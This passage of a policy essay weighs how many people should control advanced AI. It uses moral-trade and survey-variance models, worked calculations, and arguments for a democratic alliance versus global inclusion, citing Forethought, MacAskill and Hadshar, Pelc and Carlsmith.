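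The result depends on how people's wants grow with wealth. Some people may spend a fixed fraction of their budget on moral causes whatever those causes cost, in which case coordination would not raise their spending. Everyone also has a reason to let others pay. The same note recommends spreading power widely, but it warns against splitting the world into millions of independent communities because governments usually solve this problem with taxes.

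This model depends on how many people hold power, not on how varied their values are, and it works only if they agree on something. If the 340 million people of the United States all held power, they could fund a good that each of them valued at one part in 340 million. A ratio of one to five billion would require five billion people, more than any existing state has. Compatriots might also settle on a good that only they share, as in the national glory example.

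### Trade and argument between moral views

Variety matters more for moral trade. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) gives the example of Victoria, who cares most about animals, and Paul, who cares most about global poverty. She starts giving 1% of her income to the poor in exchange for him giving up meat, and each thinks the world is better for it. In another example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Since the two gifts would roughly cancel out, they both give to Oxfam instead.

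With enough resources, the gains from compromise could be huge. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a hypothetical in which one group wants a pleasant, familiar utopia and another wants as much total happiness as possible. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other reachable galaxy, both get nearly everything they want.

The essay also describes cases where similar people have little to trade. Two people who both care above all about worship, but worship different gods, can offer each other less than either could offer an environmentalist. Pairwise disagreement doesn't capture this, because it mainly measures whether people take different sides on the same issue. A country evenly split on abortion scores high on disagreement, but its two camps may have little to trade.

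Polarisation makes this worse. Pelc (2025) points out in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* that trades become scarce when people's views on every issue line up with their party, because nobody is indifferent to what the other side wants. A foreigner with different priorities might then be a better trading partner than a compatriot. None of the surveys measured directly whether this is so, though the importance of religion varies more between countries than most values do.

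Pelc also tested whether people would accept such trades, in two survey experiments with about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 election. Large majorities were open to them, more so for party politics than for reproductive rights. People with strong views were less willing, and their main practical worry was that the other side would cheat. Many respondents also disliked treating principles as tradable. Telling people that legislators trade votes, which was meant to make the idea seem normal, made them less willing. The respondents were ordinary citizens of one country, and power holders may well have stronger views.

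Different values also make threats possible. Someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless a person who cares about animals gives up resources. *Convergence and Compromise* treats such threats as a serious danger, because the harm from carrying out even a few could outweigh much of the benefit from trade.

Power holders can also change each other's minds. Forethought estimates that most of the benefit of having equals who argue back comes from moving from one ruler to between ten and a hundred, provided they talk to each other and not only to obliging AI systems. A larger group might include an advocate of a rare moral view, who could use AI to develop the strongest version of it and persuade the rest. But such advocates would be unnecessary if one power holder were curious enough to have AI systems build the best case for every known moral view. Forethought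 guesses that between one person in ten and one in 10,000 is that curious, so the benefit of including advocates of rare views runs out at around 10,000 power holders.

### How far one country's people fit the models

Together, the models put the optimal number of power holders between 10,000 and 1,000,000. Forethought thinks the optimum is higher, partly because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of people who tend to seize it. The models also assume that twice as many resources, well used, are twice as good. Forethought assumes that power holders are no more alike than random humans, and considers this a major limitation. It is most serious for small groups, such as employees of one company who carry out a coup together.

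The survey evidence suggests the assumption is roughly accurate for ordinary citizens of one country on most individual questions. It is less accurate on questions about sexuality, and probably also for the people who govern.

A large country also has enough people to include very rare types, if those types occur there at all. If one person in a million were a bodhisattva, the United States would have about 340 and Norway five or six. But a low between-country share is no evidence that a rare type occurs everywhere, because rare types barely affect that share.

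An invented example shows how much value could be lost if one country lacked a rare type of person. In one country, two people in 10,000 are bodhisattvas and one is a rival. In a second country of equal size, one person in 10,000 is a rival and there are no bodhisattvas. If the first country alone controls AI, the future achieves 67% of its possible value. If the second alone controls it, the future achieves none. Picking one country at random gives 33% on average. If they share control, there are two bodhisattvas for every two rivals, which gives 50%. Sharing helps because the first few bodhisattvas in a group matter more than later ones. If both countries had some bodhisattvas and the same ratio of bodhisattvas to rivals, sharing would gain nothing.

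### Why one country can be worth only ten random people

A group might instead aim to match the average of humanity, so that its decisions favour religion, for example, as much as the world's people do on average. A large country does surprisingly badly at this. The following calculation illustrates the point but is not a forecast about any government.

Take one survey question, and set the variance of all human answers to 1. If n people are picked at random from the whole world, the expected squared gap between their average and the world average is 1/n. Now pick one country at random, with a chance proportional to the weight it has in the between-country share, and include everyone in it. The group's average is simply the national average. Its expected squared gap from the world average is the variance of national averages, which is the between-country share, ρ. The two groups do equally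 well when:

1/n = ρ, so n = 1/ρ

If ρ is 0.1, the average of everyone in a randomly chosen country is no closer to the world average than the average of ten people chosen at random from the whole world. For n people from that country, the squared gap between their average and the world average is ρ + (1 − ρ)/n. Adding people from the country shrinks the second term but not the first, because they share whatever makes their country unusual.

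The same reasoning applies to an alliance, using the earlier formula for how much disagreement an alliance keeps. A group's expected squared gap from the world average equals the part of the world's disagreement that the group lacks on average. The table assumes that members have equal populations and shows how many randomly chosen people would have the same expected squared gap.

| Between-country share | One random country | Thirteen similar democracies | Thirteen random countries |
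|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 45 | 260 |
| 10% | 10 | 22 | 130 |
| 31% | 3 | 7 | 42 |
| 39% | 3 | 6 | 33 |

These are averages, and individual countries can do much better or worse. For survey answers about which country's people someone favours, the rough estimate of the between-country share was 33%, so a whole country represents the world only as well as three random people would.

Ten random humans would be a terrible government. They would almost certainly include no bodhisattva, and they would miss any view held by fewer than one person in a hundred or so. A country of 300 million is far better at including rare views, but it balances common ones far worse than its size suggests. An assembly of 1,000 people drawn by lot from all of humanity would balance common views better than a country but include fewer rare ones. Its average would typically be 0.03 standard deviations from the world's,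 against 0.32 for a random country, but at the rates in the earlier table, its expected value in the bodhisattva model would be only 9%.

### The case for one democracy or an alliance

The best argument for leaving AI to a large democracy is that increasing the number of people represented beyond a million or so hardly matters. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) applies this argument to an alliance. It discusses the possibility that the first project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, becomes a world government in practice because its systems soon outclass everyone else's. Moving from one ruler to 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while moving from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten.

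In Forethought's models, going from thirteen similar democracies to the whole world adds almost no value, because the gains end at a million people. But the number of people doesn't measure how much they differ. Including the whole world could still close a large gap on sexual morality, and it would bring in any tradition that the thirteen lack.

MacAskill and Hadshar prefer an alliance to a single democracy because any one country might turn authoritarian. Suppose a given democracy has a 20% chance at any time of having a leader who would try to make the project autocratic. If the change needed the support of all four members of an alliance, the chance that all four would have such leaders would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* adds that several countries writing an AI's constitution together would be less likely to make it loyal to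 one head of state.

The 0.16% figure assumes that the democracies fail independently. If there were a 5% chance of a shared shock that made all four fail at once, the total risk would be about 5%, even with each country's own risk at 20%. If three of the four governments were enough to take over, the risk would be 2.7% even with independent failures. And if one member hosted the data centres and could seize them, the alliance would be no safer than that member. In a comment on the note, Ebenezer Dukakis objects that people in different democracies might organise across borders to control the project, which would make the alliance one political arena with a single point of failure.

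A practical argument against pressing for a global democracy is that it would require the United States to give up a great deal of power, which could lead the country to refuse any partnership and go ahead alone. Defenders of global inclusion can answer that outsiders don't need an equal say to make a difference. In the auction model, distant resources are cheap, so even a small share for the rest of humanity could buy much of what its bodhisattvas want.

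MacAskill and Hadshar also suspect that global democracy would raise the risk of authoritarian rule. They report that 64% of people in a survey of 24 countries thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an alliance. However, Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) gives 31% as the median of all 24 countries, ranging from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. The 64% is probably weighted by population, so it would depend heavily on India, a plausible member of the alliance. China and Russia were not in the survey. Approving of such a system also doesn't necessarily mean wanting one. When Pew asked people how to improve their democracy, at most 1% in any country suggested replacing it with something undemocratic.

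Some supporters of democratic control worry more about who develops powerful AI first. Semafor reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in a January 2026 essay that democracies must move fast enough to stay ahead of autocracies. According to The Decoder, he wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents, and he lists mass surveillance and fully autonomous swarms of weapons among the dangers.

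Limits of that kind work only if leaders keep them when tempted to drop them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging Western projects into one would probably do more harm than good. Competing companies have commercial reasons to sell their best systems widely, and their technical experts can expose misconduct at rival companies. A single project could get some of these benefits by letting many firms adapt and sell its models, but its leaders could later reverse that policy. Merging might also prompt China to speed up its own AI development. An alliance could meet these objections by governing several projects instead of owning one.

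### The case for including everyone

Even if it included India, a democratic alliance would leave out about 70% of humanity. Those people would live with its decisions without having agreed to them, however varied its members' populations were. Forethought accepts that extreme concentration of power is unfair and often illegitimate, and says that taking this into account would favour spreading power more widely than its models do.

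MacAskill and Hadshar answer that countries outside the alliance should get major benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty. They also point out that most beings whose interests matter, including future people and animals, would have no vote under either arrangement, but that hardly justifies leaving out living people who could vote. The reassurances are a weaker point still, because on MacAskill and Hadshar's own account the leading project might be able to disarm every other military without bloodshed, and then nobody could hold it to its promises. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls it domination to live at another's mercy, even if the other party is kind.

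Some moral traditions may also have no advocates inside the alliance. Its members could read about those traditions or have AI systems argue for them, and immigrants would introduce many of them. Forethought expects that a few very curious power holders would achieve as much as real advocates could. But they would have to take seriously what the AI systems tell them, whereas adherents who held power themselves would not depend on anyone's curiosity. Traditions that people mostly live by and rarely write down are also harder to reconstruct than written ones.

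Increasing the number of power holders does least to offset people's preference for their compatriots, because each added citizen usually favours the same country. Supporters of an alliance can reply that this preference is mild and that people would give up little by being generous if resources were abundant. But members of an alliance might agree to favour each other.

The most speculative argument is that small differences in values could grow. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks how far human values would diverge if people reflected on them for a very long time and then acted on their conclusions with enormous power. Two people who both want to maximise pleasure might end up with slightly different ideas of the best pleasure, and each might regard a universe full of the other's version as nearly worthless. Carlsmith does not conclude that this would happen, and he thinks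 many people would create a future he would consider good. *Convergence and Compromise* compares present agreement to people who have walked ten metres from the same spot in slightly different directions. They are still close together, but they would be far apart after a hundred miles.

This supports including everyone only if compatriots' values drift in the same direction. Suppose the variance in some value is 100 units, 10 of them between countries. If reflection changes each person's values independently and adds 900 units of variance within countries, the between-country share falls to 1%, and one country becomes worth 100 random people. If reflection instead shifts compatriots' values together and adds 100 units between countries, the share rises to 55%, and one country is worth about two random people. Forethought doubts that people of one nation would converge with each other but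 not with foreigners, which favours independent change. Yet it also expects people to rely on AI advisers trained in different ways. If each government supplied one adviser to all its citizens, compatriots' values could well drift together.

How much that matters depends on whether early decisions become permanent. MacAskill and Hadshar want the alliance's rules to expire after a fixed number of years, as the first rules of the satellite organisation Intelsat did, so that a better-informed world can write new ones. They would also fix each country's voting weight, because a country that could create digital citizens or raise children by machine might otherwise outvote the rest. Fixed weights become unfair as populations change, which is another reason for the rules to expire. But when they expired, the alliance would control the world's most powerful AI systems, and outsiders could not force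 it to renegotiate.
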